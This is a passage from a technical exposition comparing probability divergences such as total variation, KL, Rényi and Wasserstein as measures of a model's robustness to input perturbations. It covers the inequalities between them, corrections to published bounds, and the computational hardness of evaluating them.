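Most known inequalities use four further divergences as intermediate steps. The table gives their values for the photograph, with P = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and Q = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) as before.

| Divergence | Formula | Range | P against Q | Q against P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger, H | √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ) | 0 to √2 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
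| Chi-squared, χ² | Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ | 0 to ∞ | 0.054 | 0.079 |
| Separation, S | maxᵢ (1 − pᵢ/qᵢ) | 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| Maximum divergence, D∞ | ln maxᵢ (pᵢ/qᵢ) | 0 to ∞ | 0.134 | 0.511 |

Of Hellinger, chi-squared, separation and maximum divergence, only Hellinger is a metric. Chi-squared divides each squared difference in probability by the second distribution's probability, so a change counts more if the output is rare under that distribution. Separation is the largest proportion by which any output's probability under P falls short of its probability under Q. For example, "dog" has probability 0.15 under P and 0.25 under Q, a shortfall of 40%. Maximum divergence is another name for the Rényi divergence of order ∞.

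Two of the others are also Rényi divergences on a different scale. Van Erven and Harremoës give the formulas D₁⸝₂ = −2 ln(1 − H²/2) for order 1/2 and D₂ = ln(1 + χ²) for order 2. Because Rényi divergence grows with its order, they obtain the chain

H² ≤ D₁⸝₂ ≤ KL ≤ D₂ ≤ χ².

For P against Q, these five numbers are 0.0160, 0.0161, 0.0302, 0.0529 and 0.0543. Separation belongs to the family too, since S(P, Q) = 1 − exp(−D∞(Q‖P)). This formula reverses the order of P and Q, which matters below.

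### A table of implications

Gibbs and Su collected the known inequalities between ten metrics in one diagram, which Pinot and colleagues used in their work on robustness. The table below combines the main results. In its last column, "a against b" means two distributions over two outputs, where one output has probability a under the first distribution and b under the second. δ is any small positive number.

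| Robust at ε in | Also robust in | At | Condition | Does a converse hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, order β | Rényi, any lower order | ε | none | No: 0.001 against 10⁻⁹ gives 0.013 at order 1 and 6.9 at order 2 |
| χ² | KL | ln(1 + ε) | none | No: 0.001 against 10⁻⁹ gives KL 0.013 and χ² 1,000 |
| χ² | TV | ½√ε | none | No: δ against 0 gives TV δ and χ² ∞ |
| KL | TV | √(ε/2) | none | No: δ against 0 gives TV δ and KL ∞ |
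| KL | Hellinger | √ε | none | No: δ against 0 gives Hellinger about √δ and KL ∞ |
| Hellinger | TV | ε | none | Yes: TV at ε gives Hellinger at √(2ε) |
| Maximum divergence | Separation | 1 − e^(−ε) | the bound covers both orders of comparison | Yes, if ε < 1: separation at ε gives −ln(1 − ε) |
| Separation | TV | ε | countably many outputs | No: uniform on n − 1 of n outputs against uniform on all n gives TV 1/n and separation 1 |
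| TV | Wasserstein | ε × largest distance between outputs | that distance is finite | Not on a continuous scale: certainty of 0 against certainty of δ gives Wasserstein δ and TV 1 |
| Wasserstein | TV | ε ÷ smallest distance between outputs | finitely many outputs | Yes, by the row above |

Gibbs and Su print the two uniform distributions in the wrong order in their counterexample for separation. In that order, their formula gives 1/n instead of 1. Swapping the distributions fixes the example.

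Both Wasserstein rows follow from how transport plans move probability. The Wasserstein distance is at least TV times the smallest distance between two different outputs, because every plan moves at least TV of probability at least that far. It is at most TV times the largest distance between two outputs, called the diameter of the output space, because some plan moves exactly TV of probability and moves none of it further than that. For severity grades from 1 to 5, the Wasserstein distance therefore lies between TV and 4 × TV. Moving 0.1 of probability from grade 1 to grade 2 attains the lower limit, and moving it from 1 to 5 attains the upper one. If distances between outputs can be arbitrarily large, TV gives no upper bound, as with the one-in-n chance of the number n.

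The theorem on Wasserstein robustness in the 2019 paper by Pinot and colleagues gets this conversion wrong by dividing by the diameter instead of multiplying by it. Suppose a model gives grade 1 with probability 0.55 and grade 5 with probability 0.45, and a perturbation swaps the two probabilities. KL is 0.020, and the printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.025 on the Wasserstein distance, but the true distance is 0.4. The 2021 paper has the correct version.

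### Converses that hold under extra conditions

All the counterexamples to bounding KL by TV use an output whose probability falls by a huge factor. If the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ differs from 1 by at most c for every output, TV does bound KL, because χ² is then at most 2c × TV and the chi-squared row of the table gives KL ≤ ln(1 + 2c × TV). For P against Q, c is 0.4 and the bound is 0.077, while the true KL is 0.030. *Refined Pinsker's and reverse Pinsker's inequalities for probability distributions of different dimensions* (2022) describes the optimal bound for a given TV distance and given smallest and largest ratios.

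A similar condition determines when Hellinger bounds KL. *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) proves that KL is at most a constant multiple of H² exactly when the same is true of the part of KL that comes from outputs with a ratio above 4. In the photograph example no ratio is above 4, and KL is less than twice H². A developer can therefore convert between TV, Hellinger and KL in any direction if they know that no answer's probability ever drops to less than a quarter of its original value, but few developers know this about a neural network.

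Rényi divergences of order below 1 need no such condition. *The Augustin Capacity and Center* (2018) notes that TV bounds them from above, and a short argument gives a formula. For β between 0 and 1, pᵢ^β qᵢ^(1−β) is never less than the smaller of pᵢ and qᵢ, and these smaller values add up to 1 − TV. Hence

Dᵦ(P‖Q) ≤ −ln(1 − TV) / (1 − β).

The bound grows without limit as β approaches 1. For β below 1, a small TV distance implies a small Rényi divergence and vice versa, up to constants. For β of 1 or more, a small Rényi divergence is a strictly stronger condition than a small TV distance.

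### How much TV a given KL allows

Pinot and colleagues use a conversion from KL to TV for every Rényi guarantee. The best-known such conversion is Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2 TV².

The proof starts by merging outputs. Put all outputs with pᵢ ≥ qᵢ into one group and the rest into another. TV stays the same, because the first group is the event that attains it, while KL can only fall. It is therefore enough to compare two-outcome distributions, with probabilities p and q for the first outcome. Hold p fixed and look at KL − 2(p − q)² as a function of q. It is zero at q = p, and its slope is

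(q − p) × (1/(q(1 − q)) − 4).

Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The function falls until q reaches p and rises after that, so it is never below zero.

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the same reduction to two outcomes to prove sharper inequalities. The reduction also makes it possible to compute the best bound numerically, by searching over all pairs p and q. The table shows the largest TV distance, t, that each inequality allows at four values of KL.

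| Inequality | KL is at least | KL = 0.03 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 2t² | 0.122 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 1 |
| Fourth-order | 2t² + 4t⁴/9 | 0.122 | 0.487 | 0.674 | 0.918 |
| Vajda | ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)) − 2t/(1 + t) | 0.127 | 0.536 | 0.726 | 0.900 |
| Vajda, simplified | ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)) − 1 | 0.474 | 0.635 | 0.762 | 0.905 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber | −ln(1 − t²) | 0.172 | 0.627 | 0.795 | 0.930 |
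| Vajda, improved by Gilardoni | −ln(1 − t) − (1 − t) ln(1 + t) | 0.124 | 0.505 | 0.688 | 0.875 |
| Best possible | found numerically | 0.122 | 0.486 | 0.664 | 0.865 |

Pinot and colleagues take the smaller of the fourth-order bound and the simplified Vajda bound. They cite a 2010 paper by Gilardoni for the fourth-order bound, but the bound is older. Gilardoni credits it to Kullback and Vajda in *On Pinsker's Type Inequalities and Csiszár's f-divergences. Part I*. The simplification replaces the term 2t/(1 + t) in Vajda's bound by its maximum, 1. This loosens the bound only slightly when t is near 1, but greatly when t is small. Even at KL = 0, where the two distributions are identical, the simplified bound allows a TV distance of 0.46. Taking the smaller bound avoids this problem, because the simplified bound is the smaller of the two only above a KL of about 1.88.

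The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), follows from two inequalities involving B = Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which equals 1 − H²/2, where H is the Hellinger distance. Jensen's inequality gives B ≥ exp(−KL/2), a step that *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) writes out, and an older inequality of Kraft's gives TV² ≤ 1 − B². According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter up to a KL of 1.594, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above that.

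Neither is the best explicit formula at any of the four values, although Pinsker comes very close at 0.03. The fourth-order bound is the tightest in the table up to a KL of about 1.36. Beyond that, the tightest is Gilardoni's improvement of Vajda's bound, which *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) includes in its history of these inequalities. Bretagnolle–Huber is still useful because it is short and always below 1.

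For the photograph, KL(P‖Q) is 0.0302, so Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.123 on the TV distance, which is actually 0.10. Part of the gap comes from treating "dog" and "fox" as separate labels, since merging them lowers KL to 0.0257. The rest arises because "cat" has a probability of 0.7 or 0.8, and Pinsker is tight only for events with a probability near one half. The bound is very loose for rare events. When the rate of dangerous answers rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, KL was about 0.006, which gives a bound of 0.054, but the true TV distance was 0.001.

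The other divergences give similar limits on TV for the photograph: 0.127 from Hellinger, 0.116 from chi-squared and 0.125 from maximum divergence. The last figure uses the direct bound through separation, TV ≤ 1 − exp(−D∞). Pinot and colleagues' formula treats a Rényi bound of any order as a bound on KL, and gives 0.257 from the same maximum divergence. The ratio between the two limits grows as the guarantee gets stricter. A maximum divergence of 0.01 limits TV to 0.00995 directly, but only to 0.071 through KL.

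### Whether Rényi is the strongest choice

Rényi is a family of divergences, and which other divergences a member dominates depends on its order. This qualifies a 2019 claim by Pinot and colleagues, who described Rényi as "the strongest divergence" and set out to show in an appendix that it dominates most of the classical divergences in machine learning.

A bound on Rényi divergence of any order from 1 upwards bounds TV and Hellinger, and it bounds Wasserstein if the distance between outputs has a maximum. It also bounds the appendix's Prokhorov and discrepancy metrics, which never exceed TV. Only orders of 2 or more bound chi-squared, which the appendix omits, because χ² = exp(D₂) − 1. Separation requires order ∞. If an output has probability one in a million under the first distribution and one in a billion under the second, the divergence of order 2 is only 0.001, while the maximum divergence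 (order ∞) is 6.9.

The paper's bound for its proposed defence, which uses Gaussian noise, grows in proportion to the order. The bound therefore gives no finite guarantee at order ∞, the only order that covers separation.

The proof for separation also depends on defining the Rényi divergence with the absolute value of the log-ratio, which covers both directions, whereas the usual formula covers one. With the usual formula, the claimed inequality fails for the photograph, where the separation of P from Q is 0.40 and D∞(P‖Q) is 0.134. The 2021 condition removes the problem by comparing every pair of neighbouring inputs in both orders, which the 2019 condition does not do.

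Even the Rényi divergence of order ∞ doesn't bound the Wasserstein distance when outputs are unbounded. Suppose a forecast is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1,000,000 with probability 0.1, and a perturbation raises the second probability to 0.101. The largest log-ratio in either direction is about 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance is 1,000.

The trivial distance is the strongest divergence, stronger than any Rényi divergence. If the trivial distance between two distributions is below 1, they are identical, so every other divergence between them is zero. Hardly any useful model meets this condition, so being the strongest isn't a sufficient reason to choose a divergence.

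### The price of strength

A stronger guarantee can require much more randomness. Gibbs and Su describe a process that starts from a fixed string of n symbols and repeatedly replaces the symbol at a random position with a random one from an alphabet of 2ⁿ symbols. The starting string resembles a model's input. For the result to hardly depend on that string, the process needs at most n ln n steps when the dependence is measured in TV, 2n ln n in KL and n² ln 2 in chi-squared. For n = 100, these bounds are about 460, 920 and 6,900 steps.

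Rényi divergence of order 1 or more is infinite whenever an output has positive probability under the first distribution and zero under the second, as in the move from P to R. Such a change can be harmless. Suppose a perturbation makes the classifier stop answering "fox" and divides that label's 5% among the other labels in proportion to their probabilities, which gives T = (0.842, 0.158, 0). If the photograph shows a cat, the model has become more accurate, but it fails the 2021 condition in KL at every finite ε. Truncated sampling routinely produces such zeros in language models.

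The same change gives a small divergence in the other direction. Van Erven and Harremoës show that if the first distribution is the second, Q, restricted to a set of outputs A, the Rényi divergence is −ln Q(A) at every order. Here that is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051. The 2019 condition puts the perturbed input's distribution first, so the divergence is 0.051 when a perturbation removes "fox" and infinite when a perturbation adds it. This asymmetry can be useful for safety, because new outputs are usually more worrying than missing ones. The 2021 condition removes the asymmetry by comparing the distributions in both directions.

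A common fix is to give every output a tiny minimum probability. The divergence is then finite, but its value depends mostly on the arbitrary minimum the tester chose. If "fox" has a probability of 10⁻⁶ in T, KL(P‖T) is 0.49. If it has 10⁻¹², KL is 1.18. TV is 0.05 in both cases.

Using an order below 1 is cleaner. At order 1/2, the divergence between P and T is 0.051 in both directions. But TV then bounds the divergence from above, so it stays small when only rare outputs change. If the probability of a dangerous answer rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, TV is 0.001, and the divergence must also be small. A symmetric divergence also has the same value whether a rare output is lost or gained, so it can't be small for the loss and large for the gain.

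### When a valid implication is useless

TV never exceeds 1, so Pinsker's bound gives no information once KL reaches 2. For the language model whose KL divergence adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, Bretagnolle–Huber limits TV to 0.997, which still allows an almost complete change in the answers.

Smaller values can also be useless. If a classifier errs on 15% of its answers and is robust at KL = 1, even the best possible conversion guarantees only that its error rate under attack is at most 81%. For the photograph, a TV distance below 0.325 preserves the top label, but Pinsker's inequality guarantees that distance only if KL is below 0.21.

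Because of the square root in Pinsker's inequality, making the TV limit ten times smaller requires a KL limit a hundred times smaller. A KL of at most 0.02 guarantees a TV distance of at most 0.1, but guaranteeing 0.01 requires a KL of at most 0.0002. A tester who wants a TV distance of at most 0.1 but can measure only KL would reject the change from P to Q because its KL is 0.030, even though its TV distance is exactly 0.1 and so meets the target.

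Converting a bound from one divergence to another can weaken it a lot, even when a bound on either implies a bound on the other. A TV bound of 0.1 gives a Hellinger bound of 0.447, and converting that back gives a TV bound of 0.447. For Wasserstein, the loss depends on the scale of the outputs. If a model outputs tumour widths in steps of 0.01 cm, a Wasserstein bound of 0.01 cm implies only that TV is at most 1, which is always true. If the widths range up to 30 cm, a TV bound of 0.1 allows a Wasserstein distance of up to 3 cm.

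Conversion can also lose the protection that led someone to choose the stronger divergence. With a maximum divergence of 0.01 in both directions, an output with probability one in a million can rise to at most 1.01 in a million. With the same bound on the Rényi divergence of order 2, an inequality that Pinot and colleagues use allows about one in a thousand. After conversion to a TV bound of 0.01, the output could reach one in a hundred. A developer who has proved the stronger guarantee should therefore report it alongside the TV bound, since nobody can recover it from the TV bound alone.

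## When a divergence can be computed from known distributions

A tester needs these conversions only if the divergence they want is too hard to compute directly. If they have a list of every possible output, with its probability before and after a perturbation, every f-divergence is a sum with one term per output, and a Rényi divergence is the rescaled logarithm of such a sum. A classifier with a thousand labels therefore needs about a thousand additions for any of these divergences. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a vocabulary size of 151,643 tokens for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open language models. A laptop can add up that many terms for the next token in a fraction of a second. For lists like these, ease of computation is no reason to prefer one f-divergence to another.

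Listing every possible output becomes impractical when an output has many components. Ten Qwen tokens can form about 6 × 10⁵¹ different texts, and a model that marks each of n pixels in a scan as tumour or healthy tissue has 2ⁿ possible outputs. But if the model draws the marks independently, its output distribution is a product distribution, which n probabilities fully describe. Can the divergence between two such distributions be computed from their n pairs of probabilities, without going through all 2ⁿ outputs? The results below compare the output distributions for two fixed inputs. Robustness also requires a bound over every small perturbation, which is a separate difficulty.

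### Independent components

Let P and Q be product distributions whose components have distributions P₁, …, Pₙ and Q₁, …, Qₙ. Probabilities multiply over independent components, so log-ratios add:

ln(P(x)/Q(x)) = Σᵢ ln(Pᵢ(xᵢ)/Qᵢ(xᵢ)).

Averaging both sides over outputs drawn from P gives

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ).

Rényi divergences of every order add in the same way, because the sum inside the logarithm is a product of n short sums. For the Hellinger distance H, the sum B = Σₓ √(P(x)Q(x)) = 1 − H²/2 also factorises, so B for the whole output is the product of the components' B values. For chi-squared, 1 + χ² for the whole output is likewise the product of the components' values. All of these calculations take time proportional to n.

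TV is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|, and the absolute difference between two products doesn't factorise. No formula can compute the TV distance between product distributions from their components' TV distances alone, because those distances don't determine it. For example, two coins that land heads with probabilities 0.50 and 0.55 have a TV distance of 0.05 for one toss and 0.0525 for two. Two coins with probabilities 0 and 0.05 also have a TV distance of 0.05 for one toss, but 0.0975 for two.

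### A fair coin against a slightly biased one

The next table follows the 0.50 coin and the 0.55 coin over more tosses, with the fair coin first in the asymmetric divergences.

| Tosses | KL | Chi-squared | Hellinger | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.127 |
| 100 | 0.503 | 1.73 | 0.486 | 0.384 |
| 1,000 | 5.03 | 23,163 | 1.20 | 0.887 |

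The TV column is easy to compute only because each coin has the same probability of heads on every toss. Sequences with the same number of heads then have the same ratio P(x)/Q(x), so grouping them by that number leaves TV unchanged and reduces the 2ⁿ outcomes to n + 1. The two coins' probabilities differ most on the event "at least 6 heads" for 10 tosses and "at least 526 heads" for 1,000. The biased coin gives at least 526 heads with probability 0.940 and the fair coin with probability 0.053, so the TV for 1,000 tosses is 0.887.

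KL grows in proportion to the number of tosses. TV at first grows roughly with the square root of that number, then levels off as it approaches 1. At 10,000 tosses, KL is about 50 and TV is within four millionths of 1. TV therefore can't distinguish between large changes in long outputs. If the second coin lands heads with probability 0.60 instead of 0.55, KL over 1,000 tosses rises from 5 to 20, but TV rises only from 0.887 to above 0.99.

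A tolerance in TV also becomes stricter as outputs get longer. For TV to stay below 0.1 over 1,000 tosses, the second coin's probability of heads can't exceed about 0.504. That strictness may be right for a password, where one wrong character spoils the output. For the scan, a tester who chose ε = 0.1 with single labels in mind would reject changes that nobody could see in the marked image.

### Why exact TV is #P-complete

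Comparison with counting problems gives strong evidence that no fast method exists for computing the exact TV distance between product distributions in general. Here, a method is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions about whether a solution exists, where a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time. An example is whether a logical formula can be satisfied by some choice of true and false for its variables. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many choices satisfy the formula. A problem is #P-complete if it belongs to #P and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in #P. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-complete problem, and most researchers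 believe that none exists.

*Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a counting problem known to be #P-complete. The problem is to count the subsets of a given set of whole numbers that multiply to a given target. For the numbers 2, 3 and 6 and the target 6, there are two such subsets, {6} and {2, 3}.

The proof turns each number a into a coin that lands heads with probability a/(1 + a), so 2, 3 and 6 give probabilities of 2/3, 3/4 and 6/7. The probability of a sequence of heads and tails is the product of the numbers whose coins landed heads, divided by 3 × 4 × 7 = 84. The eight possible sequences have probabilities 1/84, 2/84, 3/84, 6/84, 6/84, 12/84, 18/84 and 36/84. Counting subsets with product 6 is therefore the same as counting sequences with probability v = 6/84.

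Let P be the distribution of these three coins and a fourth that always lands heads. Let Q be the distribution of three fair coins and a fourth that lands heads with probability 8v. Each of the eight sequences in which the fourth coin lands heads then has probability 1/8 × 8v = v under Q. TV is the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over the sequences that are more likely under P, which is (6 + 12 + 30)/84 = 48/84. The two sequences with probability exactly v under P contribute nothing.

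The last step adds a fifth coin that lands heads with probability 0.51 under P and 0.49 under Q. This splits each sequence into two, one ending in heads and one in tails. If the original sequence was more likely under P, the pair contributes the same total as before, because the changes to the two contributions cancel. If it was less likely under P, the pair still contributes nothing. If it had probability exactly v, the pair now contributes 0.02v, all from the sequence ending in heads. The TV distance rises to 48.24/84. Dividing the increase, 0.24/84, by 0.02v = 0.12/84 gives 2, the number of subsets.

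Two exact TV distances therefore answer the counting question, though the construction changes slightly if v is large. In general, the last coin must have an extremely small bias so that no sequence crosses from one side of v to the other. The increase in TV can be too small to show up in the first hundred digits, so the proof doesn't rule out good approximations. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance*, an earlier paper by the same group (Bhattacharyya, Meel and colleagues, 2023), shows that the exact problem stays #P-complete even if the coins of one distribution have only three different biases.

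### What approximation recovers

A tester can approximate the TV distance with little computation. The average of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) over outputs x drawn from P converges to the TV distance, and because each term lies between 0 and 1, 10,000 draws give a standard error of at most 0.005. That is usually precise enough to tell whether TV exceeds a tolerance of 0.1, so the #P-completeness of computing it exactly is hardly an obstacle to testing robustness when P(x) and Q(x) are easy to calculate.

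Sampling of this kind fails when the distance is tiny, because a TV of 10⁻⁹ looks like zero. Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms that run in time polynomial in n and 1/η and have relative error η, which means the estimate is between 1 − η and 1 + η times the true distance, however small that is. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives a randomized algorithm of this kind for all product distributions.

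Their main step is a greedy coupling, which couples each component in the best possible way, independently of the others. Under this coupling, the probability that the two outputs differ somewhere is

G = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − TVᵢ),

where TVᵢ is the distance for component i. For ten tosses of the 0.50 and 0.55 coins, G is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.401. The true distance of 0.127 is smaller, because a coupling of whole sequences can do better than one that treats each toss separately. But it can't be more than n times smaller than G. TV is at least the largest TVᵢ, since a change in one component is already a change in the output, and G is at most the sum of all n of them.

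The remaining step is to estimate the ratio TV/G, which lies between 1/n and 1. The algorithm draws from the greedy coupling, conditioned on the two outputs being different. For each first output x, it divides max(0, P(x) − Q(x)) by the probability that the greedy coupling gives x first and something else second. This quotient never exceeds 1 and its average is TV/G, so the number of draws needed is at most proportional to n/η². Each draw takes about n steps, so the running time grows with n²/η². For the ten tosses, TV/G is about 0.32.

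Anand, Benford and Guo (2026), in *Linear Time Approximation of the TV Distance Between Product Distributions*, reduced this to n/η² for components with a fixed number of values. They had reached roughly n^1.3 for coins on their own before ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the linear algorithm from a single prompt. The algorithm picks P or Q by a hidden fair toss, draws the components from it one at a time, and updates the probability α that the source is P. The final gap between α and 1 − α averages to the TV distance but varies a lot between runs, so the algorithm instead calculates, before each draw, how much the draw will widen the gap on average, and adds up these amounts. For two tosses of the 0.50 and 0.55 coins, the final gap can be anything from 0.005 to 0.105, while the sum is 0.0548 if the first toss is heads and 0.0500 if it is tails. Both average to 0.0525, but the sum needs far fewer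 runs, and their number doesn't depend on n. Anand and colleagues also prove that any such algorithm must read a constant fraction of the input, so the dependence on n can't improve.

Similar algorithms exist for several other families:

- **Gaussians.** Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava (2025), in *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians*, change coordinates so that both distributions become products of one-dimensional Gaussians, divide each coordinate into a finite number of intervals, and apply the methods for discrete products. The best earlier formula for general Gaussians was accurate only to within a factor of about 141. If two Gaussians differ only in their means, an exact formula is available.
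- **Mixtures of products.** A model that picks one of k networks at random and then marks the pixels independently has an output distribution of this kind. The choice of network links all the pixels, so KL no longer adds over them. Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction*, approximate TV in time polynomial in both n and k. The deterministic method of Fu (2026), in *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression*, is fast only when k is small.
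- **Spin systems.** These are distributions over components with the values +1 and −1 that interact with their neighbours in a graph. In the Ising model, the probability of a configuration is proportional to a product of factors, some of which depend on whether two neighbours agree. Feng, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Approximating the total variation distance between spin systems*, showed that one can approximate TV if one can sample from both systems and approximate the constants that make their probabilities add up to 1, provided that no conditional probability is too close to zero. Li and Yang (2026), in *Deterministic Approximation of the Total Variation Distance Between Spin Systems*, removed the randomness for a range of systems in which each component has few neighbours.

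Spin systems have a sharp limit on when TV can be approximated efficiently. Feng and colleagues consider a family of Ising models in which neighbours tend to disagree. If each component has at most four neighbours, their algorithm can approximate TV as long as agreement between two neighbours has at least half the weight of disagreement. Below one half, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate TV, even roughly, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly (NP = RP), which is unlikely.

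Approximating the TV distance can be harder for one component of the output than for the whole output. For a related spin system, Feng and colleagues prove that approximating a single component's TV distance with small relative error is #P-hard, even where their algorithm handles the whole output. This is because the probability of one component's value is a sum over all combinations of the other components' values. An absolute error of 0.01 is easy to achieve in the same case, so the result matters only for tiny distances.

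### Where KL is no easier than TV

For product distributions, exact KL is easy to compute and exact TV is hard, but this isn't a general rule. A Bayesian network draws its components in order, and each component's probabilities depend on a few earlier ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved in 2023 that approximating TV between two such networks with small relative error is NP-hard, even if each component depends on at most two others.

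A simple construction leads to the same conclusion and also covers KL. Let the first components be fair coin tosses, and let later components compute, step by step, whether the tosses satisfy a given logical formula. The last component is 1 with probability 1/2 under P and 1/4 under Q if the tosses satisfy the formula, and is always 0 under both if they don't. TV, KL and chi-squared are then each a fixed positive number times the probability that random tosses satisfy the formula. Each is zero exactly when the formula has no solution, so any algorithm that approximates one of them with small relative error also decides whether a solution exists. The methods for KL in *Entropy and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Bayesian Networks* (2023) rely on exact inference, which means calculating a network's probabilities exactly and can be very slow when many components depend on each other.

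*On approximating the f-divergence between two Ising models* (Feng and Fu, 2025) shows that KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence can be approximated under the same kind of conditions as TV. Chi-squared is a stronger divergence and requires stricter conditions, because it contains the sum of P(x)²/Q(x), and squaring P doubles the strength of its interactions. Suppose every component has four neighbours, Q consists of independent fair coins, and P gives agreement between neighbours half the weight of disagreement. Both distributions are easy to sample from, and one can approximate KL and TV between them. But in P², agreement has only a quarter of the weight of disagreement, which is below the tractable limit of one half. Feng and Fu prove that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates chi-squared with small relative error in such cases unless NP = RP.

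All of these algorithms need a formula for the probabilities, at least up to a constant factor. For a noisy neural network, a tester may have only a program that turns random numbers into outputs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note in their work on Gaussians that approximating TV between the output distributions of two such programs to within 0.1 is believed to be hard, because a fast method would break certain cryptosystems. This difficulty arises only when there are too many possible outputs to count how often each occurs. Pinot and colleagues' complaint about the computation TV requires is therefore justified for noisy networks with complex outputs, but much less so for a classifier with ten labels.

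### Computing the Wasserstein distance

For numerical outputs, the Wasserstein distance is easy. Let F_P⁻¹(u) be the quantile function of P, which gives the value with a share u of the probability at or below it. Then

W(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ |F_P⁻¹(u) − F_Q⁻¹(u)| du.

The quantile formula matches outputs in order of size. If a model gives the widths 2.0, 3.0 and 5.0 cm with equal probability and a perturbation changes them to 2.1, 4.0 and 5.0 cm, the distance is (0.1 + 1.0 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.37 cm. Matching in order gives the smallest total distance because uncrossing two routes never increases it. The crossed routes 1 to 5 and 2 to 4 total 4 + 2 = 6, the same as the uncrossed routes 1 to 4 and 2 to 5. With squared distances, the crossed routes total 20 and the uncrossed ones 18. The quantile formula therefore also works with squared gaps, as in the drug-dose example, whereas the area between the two cumulative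 distribution functions gives only the unsquared version.

For N outputs with arbitrary distances between them, the linear program for the optimal transport plan has N² unknowns. That is 25 unknowns for five severity grades and 100 million for 10,000 texts. According to *Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (Taşkesen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and Kuhn, 2021), the best exact methods take time of order N^2.5.

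Entropic regularization is a faster approximation. It adds a term to the cost that favours plans which spread probability over many routes. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the best plan under this new cost by rescaling a table whose entries start as exp(−s(i, j)/λ), where s(i, j) is the distance between outputs i and j, and λ sets the weight of the added term. It rescales the rows so that their sums match P, then the columns so that their sums match Q, and repeats until both hold. To get within a given error of the optimal cost, it needs time of order N² divided by the square of that error.

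The spreading can raise the transport cost. Suppose P and Q are identical, each with two equally likely outputs at distance 1. The regularized plan then has a transport cost of 0.12 instead of 0 with λ = 0.5, and 0.00005 with λ = 0.1. It is still a valid transport plan, so its cost can never be less than the true Wasserstein distance. The regularization may therefore cause a tester to reject a robust model, but it won't cause them to accept a fragile one.

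The linear program doesn't help when one distribution is continuous. Taşkesen and colleagues proved that computing the Wasserstein distance is #P-hard even if one distribution is uniform on a high-dimensional cube and the other has only two points. A year later, *Discrete Optimal Transport with Independent Marginals is #P-Hard* (Taşkesen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2022) showed the same for the uniform distribution on the corners of an n-dimensional cube, which is equivalent to n fair coin tosses. With squared distances, the optimal plan sends a corner to one point or the other depending on whether a weighted sum of its coordinates exceeds a threshold. Finding the threshold means counting the corners below it, which is the #P-complete problem of counting the sets of items that fit into a knapsack. As with TV, the hardness result applies to very precise answers. For two points, the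 2022 paper also gives an algorithm whose running time grows with 1/error instead of with the number of correct digits.

If both distributions are products, the difficulty goes away when the distance between two outputs is s, the number of components in which they differ. Under any coupling, the average of s is the sum of the probabilities that each component differs, which is at least Σᵢ TVᵢ. The greedy coupling attains this minimum, so the Wasserstein distance is exactly Σᵢ TVᵢ, which takes only n additions to compute. For the two coins it is 0.05n, or 5% of the tosses at any length. For the marked scan, it means the outputs can be paired so that 5% of the pixels change on average, which is easier to interpret than a TV of 0.887.

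### Hardness after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

None of the hardness results above depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. Many lower bounds in computer science assumed this hypothesis, under which 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, needs exponential time. The results above assume only that no polynomial-time algorithms exist for NP-hard or #P-hard problems, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT is faster than exponential but not polynomial.

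The refutation weakens what one can infer from these results. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that the algorithm also counts the solutions of a formula in less than exponential time. #P-completeness is therefore no longer a reason to expect exact TV to take exponential time. But the algorithm does not immediately give a fast way to compute TV, because translating a TV problem with n components into a logical formula can produce one with far more than n variables.

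## Guaranteeing robustness to every small perturbation by adding noise

The methods described so far compare the output distributions for two given inputs. An (α, ε)-robust model has to pass that comparison for every perturbation of size at most α, and there are far too many to try. A photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Even if an attacker could only raise or lower each number by one fixed step, one photograph would have 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, altered versions.

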